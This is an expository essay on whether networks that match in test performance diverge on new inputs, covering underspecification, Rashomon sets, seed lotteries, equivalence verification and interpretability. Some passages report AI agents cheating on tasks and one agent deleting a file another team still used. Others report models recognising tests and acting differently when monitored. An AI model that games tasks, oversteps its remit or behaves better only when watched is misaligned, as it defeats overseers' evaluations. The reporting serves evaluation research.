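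Task frequency mattered too. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common online as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" from a shift of 12.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason step by step, found the same pattern at higher accuracy. On the cipher, o1's score ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. On the original tests, it did about equally well on common and rare versions of a task. But when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 was better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order.

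GPT-4 and o1 are now old models, and these scores are weak evidence about current ones. The method still matters for the argument because the researchers predicted where the models would fail without looking inside them. But their predictions only covered kinds of input, so we can't use them to identify the particular messages a model will decode incorrectly.

### What average scores leave out

Critics of the fourth view can accept all the lines but still object that an average doesn't show which inputs two networks treat alike. Two networks with the same accuracy may make all the same errors or entirely different ones. The agreement line helps to estimate how often they disagree, but not on which inputs. A hospital that replaces one network with another needs to know whether the new one will miss tumors that the old one would have caught. The Pythia runs had similar accuracy but only moderate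 agreement, and runs of the language model BERT that match in training can diverge much further on unfamiliar sentences.

Models with similar abilities may still behave differently. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

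These agents are not perfectly matched in ability, which might explain some of these differences. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) make this less likely. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tasks, but more capable models didn't do so consistently more or less often. AISI attributes the differences largely to how developers trained each model. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% for three successive OpenAI models, with 475 runs each. Each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the figures show no clear trend.

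Supporters of the fourth view can answer that Gray Swan and the institute found these differences by watching what the models did, not by studying their mechanisms. This is fair, but it changes the claim. Accuracy would no longer be enough to predict a model's behavior elsewhere, and engineers would need a separate test for each kind of behavior they care about, including kinds they haven't yet thought to test.

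## How far networks that agree in training diverge elsewhere

Two networks with the same test score could behave almost identically or very differently on other inputs. If performance in training predicts performance elsewhere, retraining a network with a new random seed should barely change its performance on those inputs. A large change must be due to something the test score doesn't measure.

### One hundred copies of BERT

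In an early test, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT further to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They did this 100 times from the same pretrained BERT with the same examples, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer.

On ordinary test examples, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two networks gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average. All 100 got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong.

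The researchers then tested the networks on sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. A network can do well on ordinary examples by assuming that a sentence follows from another whenever it reuses that sentence's words. This fails when the subject and object trade places, since "the lawyer visited the doctor" does not follow from "the doctor visited the lawyer". On such pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% (guessing would give 50%). Because there were only two possible answers and the worst network got every pair wrong, it disagreed with the best network on 66.2% of them. An average pair of networks disagreed on about 7% of ordinary examples.

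The networks' results were reasonably consistent on five of the test's six main categories. On the sixth, where reused words are misleading, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many equally good sets of weights, and that weak inductive biases do little to favor one over another.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same problem in vision, medicine, language and genomics. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar expected error on the training distribution. This is a problem when those predictors behave differently on other distributions.

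An epidemic model provides a simple example. At first almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both give growth of 0.1 per day. But in the standard equations, the five-day disease peaks with about 6% of the population infected at once, and the 20-day disease with about 30%. A program that fits the model to early case counts can return either pair of values, depending on where its search begins.

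For neural networks, the researchers followed a simple protocol:

1. Train the same network several times, changing only a minor detail such as the random seed.
2. Confirm that the copies score almost equally well on ordinary test data.
3. Run stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behavior.
4. Check whether the copies' results vary widely, whether ordinary test scores predict the variation, and whether it is more than sampling noise.

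In one experiment, 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, were trained on ImageNet. Their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large.

The copies were also tested on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. Their average accuracy fell to 25.9%, with a standard deviation of just 0.2 points. Yet two copies disagreed on an average of 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 24.5% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object. Someone could therefore predict a copy's ObjectNet score quite well from the other copies' scores, but not its answer to a particular image.

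In a second case study, the researchers pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 networks scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test measured how closely a network's use of gender as a clue followed the actual share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some networks relied on the stereotype much more than others. On a sentence-similarity task, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

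D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this problem from failures that every good model shares. For example, one skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Their judgment may have drawn on information missing from the image, so the most accurate predictor on those data had to use the ink, and retraining with another seed would not help. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, a network that ignores the shortcut can score as well as one that uses it, and networks trained with different seeds fail to different degrees.

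Engineers can detect underspecified failures by training several copies of a network and looking for inputs on which they disagree. This method misses shared failures, where the copies agree on the wrong answer, as may have happened with the blond men in CelebA.

### Rashomon sets and conflicting predictions

Related research considers all the nearly best models together. The statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect in 2001 after Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) describes an experiment in which Breiman retrained a small network 100 times and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

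For a class of models F, a reference model f₀, an error measure L and a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

R = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f₀) + ε}.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, introduced two measures of how much its members conflict. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model in the set contradicts f₀. Discrepancy is the largest share of people for whom any single model contradicts f₀. For n people x₁ to xₙ,

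ambiguity = (1/n) · Σᵢ max over f in R of 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)],

discrepancy = max over f in R of (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose ten people apply for a loan and a network f₀ correctly predicts whether nine of them will repay. With ε = 10%, another network belongs to the set if it makes at most two errors. Suppose three others qualify.

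| Network | Wrong about applicants | Contradicts f₀ on applicants |
|---|---|---|
| f₀ | 10 | none |
| A | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 10 |
| B | 3, 4 | 3, 4, 10 |
| C | 5, 10 | 5 |

Six of the ten applicants would get a different decision from at least one network, so ambiguity is 60%. The most decisions any single network changes is three, so discrepancy is 30%. Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy cannot exceed 2L(f₀) + ε, which is also 30% here.

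Ambiguity has no such limit. If the class contained networks with every possible pattern of errors, then for each applicant some network with at most two errors would contradict f₀, and ambiguity would be 100%. This is realistic for large networks, because a few extra neurons can change the answer on one input without changing the others. The complete Rashomon set of a large network may therefore contain a conflicting prediction for almost every applicant. It is more useful to know how much the networks that training produces disagree.

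Both measures also treat a small difference in scores as a complete conflict if it changes the top answer. Hsu and Calmon proposed Rashomon capacity to avoid this. For one person x, it is 2 to the power C, where

C = max over w of min over q of Σ w(f) · KL(f(x)‖q).

Here w weights the models in the set, q is a central set of scores for them, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in bits. The capacity is 1 if every model gives the same scores. It equals the number of classes if, for every class, some model gives that class a score of 1. Two models with scores of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have a capacity of about 1.45. For scores of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), the capacity is about 1.0002, although the two models' top classes differ in both cases.

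### Sampling a set that nobody can list

For simple models, researchers can calculate exactly how much classifiers of similar accuracy disagree. Marx and colleagues did so for linear classifiers that predict whether defendants will reoffend, using the COMPAS data set. One classifier was only 1% less accurate than the best but contradicted it for more than 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one classifier within that 1% margin contradicted the best one, a share called the ambiguity.

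Nobody can list a neural network's Rashomon set in this way, because the weights can vary continuously, so the set is usually infinite. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to sample it instead. One is to retrain the network with different seeds. Another is to adjust a trained network's weights to push one person's score as far as possible while keeping the error within the tolerance. A third is dropout, which switches off random neurons in a trained network and keeps the versions that still perform well. According to *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024), dropout can be 20 to 5,000 times faster than the alternatives.

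A sample can only underestimate the ambiguity of the whole set, since a network outside the sample might give someone else a different prediction than f₀ does. Retraining is the most relevant method for an engineer about to retrain a model, while adjusting the weights shows what other nearly equal models exist, whether or not training would find them.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks and varied the starting weights, the order of the data and the dropout pattern separately. On CIFAR-10, where average accuracy was about 86%, networks that performed almost equally well gave conflicting answers on up to about half of the test images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, average accuracy was about 93% and such networks typically gave conflicting answers on less than 20% of the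 test images.

These figures are high partly because an image counts if even one network disagrees with the rest. This effect can be large. Pairs of the 100 BERT networks disagreed on an average of only 7% of ordinary examples, but on 28% of the examples some of the 100 were right and others wrong.

The size of a Rashomon set is a poor guide to how much its members disagree. Apicella and colleagues found that, on tabular data, varying the starting weights usually produced fewer nearly best networks than varying the data order, but the networks it produced disagreed with each other more.

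Conflict can also be much rarer than the theoretical limits allow. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied 78 simple scoring models for prisons in Catalonia. Two models chosen at random agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. The paper's bound allows average agreement as low as 54% for 78 models that are each wrong 35% of the time. The models gave quite different weights to the same facts about a person, but most of their conflicts concerned people close to the cutoff. The models were linear and also had to satisfy fairness and other constraints, which may have made them more alike than unconstrained networks would be.

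Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, found that averaging several fine-tuned language models reduced conflicting predictions. But they warn that models can agree and all be wrong.

All these figures describe inputs from the training distribution. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, point out that research on Rashomon sets generally ignores out-of-distribution inputs, while research on underspecification concerns models that agree in training but differ elsewhere. Low ambiguity on familiar inputs therefore doesn't rule out divergence on new ones. In one of their experiments, three networks gave the same answers to most training and validation questions about pictures but relied on different parts of the pictures.

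One definition of a problem's degree of underspecification is the share of the model class taken up by the largest group of models that all have low training and validation error but give different predictions from each other on almost every out-of-distribution input. This condition is too strict if taken literally, because three yes-or-no classifiers can't all give different answers for the same input. That doesn't affect the practical conclusion that, without further assumptions, validation scores from the training distribution cannot show which model will do best outside it.

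### The 278 pretraining runs

Engineers often train a network in two stages, first on a large general data set (pretraining) and then on a particular task (fine-tuning). In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) tested whether pretrained networks with similar error are equally good starting points for fine-tuning.

Yang and Park built an artificial world of 5,175 cities, divided into the Americas and everywhere else. They pretrained 278 small transformers on text about it, changing only the seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. The text contained facts such as the distance between two cities, identified only by codes. It didn't include the cities' coordinates, so a network could learn the map only from the relations between cities.

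They then fine-tuned each network to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In every fine-tuning example, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test combined cities from both groups. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10° of the true angle, so random guessing would score 6% and always giving the most common angle would score 10%.

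The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but each network's best accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. The researchers counted a network as generalizing only if it scored above 20.5%, and 216 of the 278 networks did not. Only 15 reached 30%.

Pretraining loss only weakly predicted performance on the mixed test, accounting for 17% of the variation. Two of the 27 networks with the lowest loss were among the 15 best on the test, about as many as expected by chance. Accuracy on new examples of the familiar kind was not a much better predictor. Median accuracy on those examples was 89%, but many networks that scored well on them failed the mixed test.

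Yang and Park also ruled out some simpler explanations:

- They compared 266 of the networks at the point where each first reached the same loss, and accuracy on the mixed test still ranged from 8% to 45%.
- They fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen networks ten times each. The pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variation in the results, far more than the fine-tuning seed.
- They combined the starting weights of ten runs with each other's data orders. A run's original score predicted neither how its starting weights did with other orders nor how its data order did with other starting weights.

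### Copying outputs and copying representations

Yang and Park suspected that the map each network had formed in its internal layers was the cause. In a separate version of the experiment, they supplied each city's true coordinates to the network's layers throughout training, and accuracy on the mixed test rose from 17% to 90%. When they gave each city another city's coordinates instead, accuracy stayed at 17%, so a consistent label for each city was not enough to improve it.

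They then tried to improve poor networks by distillation from a good one. One method trained the poor network to match the good network's next-token probabilities on ordinary pretraining text. The other trained it to match the good network's activity in the fifth of six layers. The table shows the results for two poor networks and one whose pretraining text had never related the Americas to the rest of the world.

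| Network improved | Agreement with good network before and after copying outputs | Mixed test, plain fine-tuning | Mixed test, outputs copied | Mixed test, representation copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor network 1 | 81% → 83% | 9.6% | 7.3% | 28.0% |
| Poor network 2 | 81% → 84% | 7.5% | 7.3% | 27.1% |
| Network with separate groups | 76% → 81% | 8.0% | 7.8% | 32.0% |

Copying the representation improved the networks' ability to generalize, while copying the outputs only made them behave more alike. For the network with separate groups, copying the representation related the two maps to each other, which later training could not do. Networks of this kind still failed in all 25 attempts when the researchers trained them further on text that related the two groups.

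However, copying the representation produced a lasting improvement only if the recipient kept matching the good network's activity during fine-tuning. When the researchers stopped the copying before fine-tuning, the two poor networks ended at 13% and 10%.

Yang and Park repeated the experiment with the ten public seeds of two Pythia language models, with 160 million and 410 million weights. They taught the models invented facts about which city a person lived in and which country that city was in. They then asked the models which country a person lived in, for people whose two facts the models had learned but never had to combine. After plain fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across seeds of the smaller model and from 30% to 54% across seeds of the larger one.

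Copying a strong seed's representation near the end of the network raised the weakest small model's accuracy from 22% to 40%. As a control, the researchers kept the weak model close to its own original representation, which gave 26%. In the larger models, copying from deep layers beat this control in 22 of 24 settings. Copying outputs brought next-token agreement to 92–96%, but accuracy stayed close to that of plain fine-tuning. Copying from early layers did no better than the control.

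It is less clear that the recipients acquired the good network's own ability. The researchers chose the strong Pythia seeds by their scores under fine-tuning that limited changes to the representation. One of the two strong seeds at the larger size scored only 30% under plain fine-tuning, yet copying its representation raised one weak model from 28% to as much as 51%. Yang and Park argue that plain fine-tuning can damage a good representation, so a network's score under plain fine-tuning may not reflect how useful its representation is.

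They describe their findings as mostly synthetic and don't know whether the same holds for much larger pretraining runs. Copying achieved about 28%, compared with 90% for supplying the true map.

### What the results favor

These results count against the strongest form of the fourth view, that nothing beyond test performance needs to be studied. A weaker form is still defensible, because average scores on a broad test such as ObjectNet hardly varied between copies. The large differences appeared on particular kinds of input for which the training data were consistent with more than one rule. Supporters could also argue that larger models will diverge less, since there is some evidence that models converge as they grow. If a hundred copies of a current large model differed by only a point or two on every stress test, the divergence found so far would mainly be a property of small networks.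 D'Amour and colleagues found mixed evidence on this. Copies of a larger image classifier, pretrained on 300 million images, varied less than copies of ResNet-50 on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast.

The inductive-bias view allows for such divergence. But the BERT networks shared an architecture, a training procedure and most of their starting weights, so knowing their bias would not have shown which of them would fail on swapped subjects and objects. McCoy and colleagues propose that stronger biases would reduce the spread, which could be tested by checking whether networks with such biases vary less.

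The copying experiments are the best evidence here for looking inside a network, because directly changing the representation also changed the outcome. An extensionalist can object that the outputs matched only partly after copying, with 83% or 84% agreement for the two poor networks. If a much closer match also improved generalization, the representation would have no special role. The Pythia results make this less likely, since agreement above 90% brought almost no gain.

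Two networks that match on every input can still diverge after the same training update, because a network's input-output function doesn't determine how it will change under further training. For example, relu(x) and 2·relu(x/2) are the same function, and both have the form a·relu(bx), with a slope of ab for positive x. A small training step on the same example changes this slope in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 for relu(x) and 4.25 for 2·relu(x/2), so the two networks are no longer equivalent after one step.

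However, showing that a representation causes an outcome is easier than using it to predict one. Yang and Park's study of 270 networks trained to match parentheses addresses prediction more directly. Simple summaries of the representation's geometry hardly correlated with generalization. A better method tested how well the new task's answers could be read from the pretrained network's activity, but only seven of the 27 networks it ranked highest were among the 15 that generalized best. Behavior also helped predict generalization, but only once fine-tuning had begun. After the first 4% of fine-tuning, accuracy on familiar examples ranked the networks roughly by how well they would generalize.

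## Whether equivalence on a whole domain can be proved

On the extensional view, a claim that two networks agree on untried inputs needs statistical evidence or a proof. Testing a random sample of inputs can show that disagreements are rare under the distribution sampled. A proof can rule them out for every input in a region, but so far such proofs cover only small networks and mostly small regions.

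### What a sample of inputs shows

Suppose two networks disagree on a share d of the inputs from some distribution. The chance that n independent inputs reveal no disagreement is (1 − d)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−dn). This falls to 5% when dn = ln 20, or about 3. So if n inputs reveal no disagreement, we can say with 95% confidence that

d < 3/n (approximately).

For n = 10,000, this gives the 0.03% limit mentioned earlier. A post office that reads a million digits a day could still get up to 300 disagreements a day, and they might all involve the same style of handwriting. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require testing three million inputs.

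The limit applies only to the distribution the sample was drawn from, and it assumes that the sample was not used to choose the networks. Suppose an engineer makes 20 compressed versions of a network, each of which disagrees with the original on 0.03% of inputs, and tests each version on a separate sample of 10,000 inputs. Each version has only a 5% chance of showing no disagreement, but the chance that at least one shows none is 64%.

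### How verification works

Formal verification covers every input in a region, whereas a test checks only one, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. If verification succeeds, it returns either a proof of the claim or a counterexample, which is an input that violates it.

For example, suppose a network computes 1.04·relu(x) + 1.04·relu(−x), and a compressed copy rounds both 1.04 weights to 1. An engineer wants to prove that the two networks' outputs differ by less than 0.05.

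1. State the input region, here all x from −1 to 1.
2. Bound the difference. Each neuron outputs between 0 and 1 and adds 0.04 times its output to the difference, so the difference is at most 0.08. This is too loose to prove the claim.
3. Split the region at x = 0. Only one neuron is active on each half, so the difference there is at most 0.04.
4. Return the result, here a proof. If the claim had been that the outputs differ by less than 0.03, trying x = 1 would have given a counterexample, since the difference there is 0.04.

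The first bound was too high because it allowed both neurons to be fully active at once, which no input can cause. Loose bounds like this can produce false counterexamples. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to check a suspected counterexample by running it through the network. If it is false, the verifier splits the problem and tries again. The tool in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) keeps a queue of undecided regions and stops when the queue is empty or time runs out.

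Bounding the difference between the two outputs directly helps. Separate bounds would put the original's output between 0 and 2.08 and the copy's between 0 and 2, which allows a difference of 2.08. Proving the claim with separate bounds would require pieces of the domain less than 0.01 wide near x = 1.

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, built a tool called VeryDiff that tracks the difference through every layer. If the values entering a layer are x in one network and y in the other, and the layer's weights are W₁ and W₂, then

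W₁x − W₂y = W₁(x − y) + (W₁ − W₂)y.

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the difference between the two networks' weights in this layer. Both tend to be small if the networks have similar weights. The ReLU step usually needs an approximation when a neuron's input could be positive or negative, so smaller regions give tighter bounds.

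VeryDiff splits a region by halving the range of one input at a time, which doesn't guarantee an answer. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) describes a method that always finishes given enough time. It splits the region until both networks are linear on each piece, then compares their coefficients. It can also map the part of the region where the networks differ by more than ε, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially. An early exact method in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* took about 15 hours on nine test problems.

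### Tolerance, top class and confidence

Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff on networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions, read handwritten digits and classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. In each problem, the second network was a pruned copy of the first. The researchers had removed some of its neurons or weights and often trained it further. VeryDiff could run for up to two minutes per problem, or ten for the particle networks, on an ordinary desktop processor.

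| Networks and claim | Largest network | Input region | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, scores within 0.05 | Layers of 50 neurons | Set ranges for five inputs | 306 | 150 | 153 |
| Digits, scores within 1 | Two layers of 100 | Close to one image | 701 | 352 | 62 |
| Digits, same top class | Three layers of 1,024 | Close to one image | 2,400 | 1,433 | 152 |
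| Particles, same top class when the original is confident | Two layers of 80 | Up to three standard deviations for each of 16 inputs | 1,600 | 77 | 1,427 |

"Close to one image" means that every pixel could change by a few gray levels, or that about 15 to 24 chosen pixels could take any value while the rest stayed fixed.

For claims about scores, tracking the difference raised the number of digit problems the tool proved from 23 to 352, out of 701. It slightly hindered proofs of top-1 equivalence, because even a tight bound on the scores doesn't settle the top class when two classes are almost tied. The table therefore gives the top-1 result without tracking (with it, the tool proved 1,401).

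Teuber and colleagues therefore proposed δ-top-1 equivalence, which requires the second network to choose the first network's top class whenever the first has a confidence of at least δ. Classifiers usually compute confidence with the softmax function, which turns scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities e^(zᵢ)/Σe^(zⱼ). A confidence of δ then implies that the top score leads every other score by at least

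ln(δ/(1 − δ)),

which is 2.2 for δ = 0.9 and 4.6 for δ = 0.99. Differences of less than half this lead can't change the top class, so for δ = 0.9 it is enough to prove that the scores differ by less than about 1.1.

VeryDiff took 300 seconds to prove this kind of equivalence at δ = 0.9 for one particle network with two layers of 20 neurons. Without difference tracking, it had covered only 19% of the region when it reached the ten-minute limit. α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, proved 18 of the particle problems, while VeryDiff proved 77. On the problems both proved, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times as fast.

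The guarantee is weak because it allows any disagreement when the first network is unsure. Some of the proofs only covered inputs on which that network's confidence was at least 99.99999%. If its confidence never reaches the threshold in the region, the guarantee holds no matter how much the two networks disagree there.

Newer work has extended these techniques to related problems. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) compares one network's outputs on two similar inputs across a whole input space. Its method handles networks with up to 500 neurons and 561 inputs, while the previous best method reached 15 neurons. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares a full network with one of its own circuits and proves that their scores for the correct class stay close to each other for all inputs near a given one.

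### Why proofs usually fail on large regions

A large region often contains a boundary between two classes, where the top two scores are tied. Changing the weights even slightly usually moves the boundary, and the original and changed networks then classify the inputs between its old and new positions differently. Top-1 equivalence can hold there only if the boundary is in exactly the same place for both networks. A proof is much more likely to succeed on a small neighborhood around a clearly written 8, because the neighborhood probably contains no boundary and the bounds are tighter on small regions.

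The particle results show that real disagreements, rather than loose bounds, cause most of the failures. VeryDiff found real counterexamples in 1,427 of the 1,600 problems (89%). Pruning badly damaged 17 of the 40 copies, reducing their accuracy from about 75% to below 57%. Each copy appeared in 40 problems, so these 17 account for at most 680 of the problems with counterexamples. The other 23 copies stayed within about one percentage point of the original's accuracy, yet at least 747 of their 920 problems had counterexamples.

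However, some of these disagreements may never matter in practice, because the regions allowed every combination of the 16 inputs within the chosen ranges, including combinations that no particle collision would produce. The regions in the digit problems are instead too small. A post office will rarely receive a digit that matches one of 100 reference images to within a few gray levels, so the proofs cover almost none of the digits it has to read.

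Counterexamples can still help engineers improve a compressed network. In *CEG4N*, Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022) looked for the fewest bits that could store each layer's weights without changing the top class near chosen inputs. Whenever the verifier found a counterexample, they added it to a list of inputs that the next version had to classify correctly. Their largest networks had 300 neurons.

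### Why no known method is always fast

Anyone can check a counterexample by running both networks on it, but finding one can be very hard. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* proves that deciding whether two ReLU networks are equivalent within a tolerance ε is coNP-complete. The proof starts from the known hard problem of deciding whether any input makes a network's output satisfy given conditions. It then constructs a second network that differs from the first by at least ε if and only if such an input exists.

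Teuber and colleagues prove that top-1 equivalence is also coNP-complete. Finding a counterexample is therefore as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. If a method could settle every case in time polynomial in the problem's size, P would equal NP, which nobody has proved or refuted. They also show that δ-top-1 equivalence is coNP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem in coNP.

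These results concern the worst case, so they don't rule out quick answers for particular networks. VeryDiff settled 303 of the 306 aircraft problems within two minutes each.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, two networks can differ on some inputs even though no efficient query-based test can tell them apart.

### From the verified network to the deployed one

Most proofs concern an idealized network that calculates with exact real numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes this theoretical network from the deployed one, which rounds its results. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, for instance, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0 instead of 1. Two networks that are equivalent in exact arithmetic can therefore give different outputs on a computer. Teuber and colleagues point out that none of the available equivalence tools has a principled way to rule this out.

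### Tests that a model can recognize

Language models raise a further problem because they may recognize that an input is a test. AISI found that every model it examined could reliably distinguish its test scenarios from deployment data when asked to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models sometimes change their behavior depending on whether they are being monitored. The clues a model uses to recognize a test are part of its input, so test prompts and ordinary prompts belong to different domains, and two models that agree on test prompts can still disagree on ordinary ones.

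*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes cheated on a task by taking a shortcut. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced the share of runs with a shortcut from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the findings very tentative.

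Suppose another model takes the shortcut in 7% of runs with or without the added line. A tester who always included the line would measure the same rate for this model and Fable 5.2, but without it the rates would be 7% and 34%. A proof would avoid this problem if it covered prompts with and without the line. But the largest networks in Teuber and colleagues' experiments had about 3,000 neurons, far fewer than a current language model.

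## Whether internal mechanism predicts behaviour on new inputs

A network's mechanism in one sense predicts its behavior on new inputs, because the weights determine every output. But working out an output from the weights is the same as running the network, which an extensionalist would count as testing it on that input.

The main question is whether a short description of the mechanism, worked out from familiar inputs, predicts behavior on new inputs better than evidence that is easier to obtain. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask interpretability researchers to make this kind of prediction, stating in advance what should happen under given conditions, as other scientists do. In their example, a researcher who found that a translation model represents professions and genders in overlapping ways could predict errors about female doctors,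 even if none appear in the available data.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, give the comparison a mathematical form. Let D be a record of the network's past answers, together with any explanations it gave, and let W be a description of its internals. A(D) is the highest accuracy that anyone could reach on new inputs using D, and A(D, W) is the highest accuracy using both. They prove that

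0 ≤ A(D, W) − A(D) ≤ √(I/2),

where I is the information, in nats, that W adds about the output for someone who already has D and the new input. If W contains all the weights, A(D, W) is 100%, which is the trivial sense of prediction. A useful W is much shorter. To raise accuracy by five percentage points, it must add at least 0.005 nats per input, which is less than 1% of the information in an evenly balanced yes-or-no answer.

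Nobody can compute A(D) for a real network, so each study compares its method with a specific alternative, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

### Counting or nesting

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to answer yes or no to strings of parentheses. Two rules fit all the training strings. The counting rule gives "yes" if the string has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones at any point from left to right, as in a correctly written formula.

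| String | Opening minus closing, after each symbol | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0 | yes | yes | Training |
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | no | no | Training |
| `())(()` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | yes | no | New strings only |

All 1,000 new strings were of the third kind, so a network that counts would output "yes" for every one, and a network that follows the nesting rule would output "no".

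Li and colleagues trained networks with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. They trained 15 networks with each combination, using different seeds. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but their answers to the new strings ranged from all "yes" to all "no".

Depth and weight decay had the most influence on the rule a network learned:

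- No one-layer network learned nesting. With weight decay, all of them counted. Without it, 18 of 30 answered "yes" to a new string whenever it began with an opening parenthesis.
- Two-layer networks tended toward nesting, and weight decay strengthened the tendency.
- Three-layer networks varied the most, and weight decay made counting more common.

Weight decay therefore doesn't favor one rule in general, which makes it hard to predict the outcome from a preference for simplicity. Among networks with the same settings, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data could also shift the share of nesting answers by more than 90 percentage points.

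The 18 networks that judged new strings by their first symbol can't have relied on that rule for familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the familiar "no" strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. If so, a part of the mechanism with no visible effect on familiar inputs can determine the answers to new ones.

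### Forecasting the rule from attention

An attention head passes information between positions in a transformer's input, using weights that set how much comes from each position. Li and colleagues examined these weights at the end of the string, where the network gives its answer. They call a position a violation if closing parentheses outnumber opening ones by that point, as at the third and fourth positions of `()))`.

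A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold separates its weights on the violations from its weights on the other positions. For `()))`, weights of (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) would both qualify. The researchers flagged a network if at least one of its heads tracked violations on 80% or more of the familiar strings that contained both violations and other positions.

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of the flagged ones gave the nesting answer to more than half of the new strings. The flag missed about a third of the networks that did so. This may be because a transformer can also check nesting with nearly uniform attention, which leaves no such pattern.

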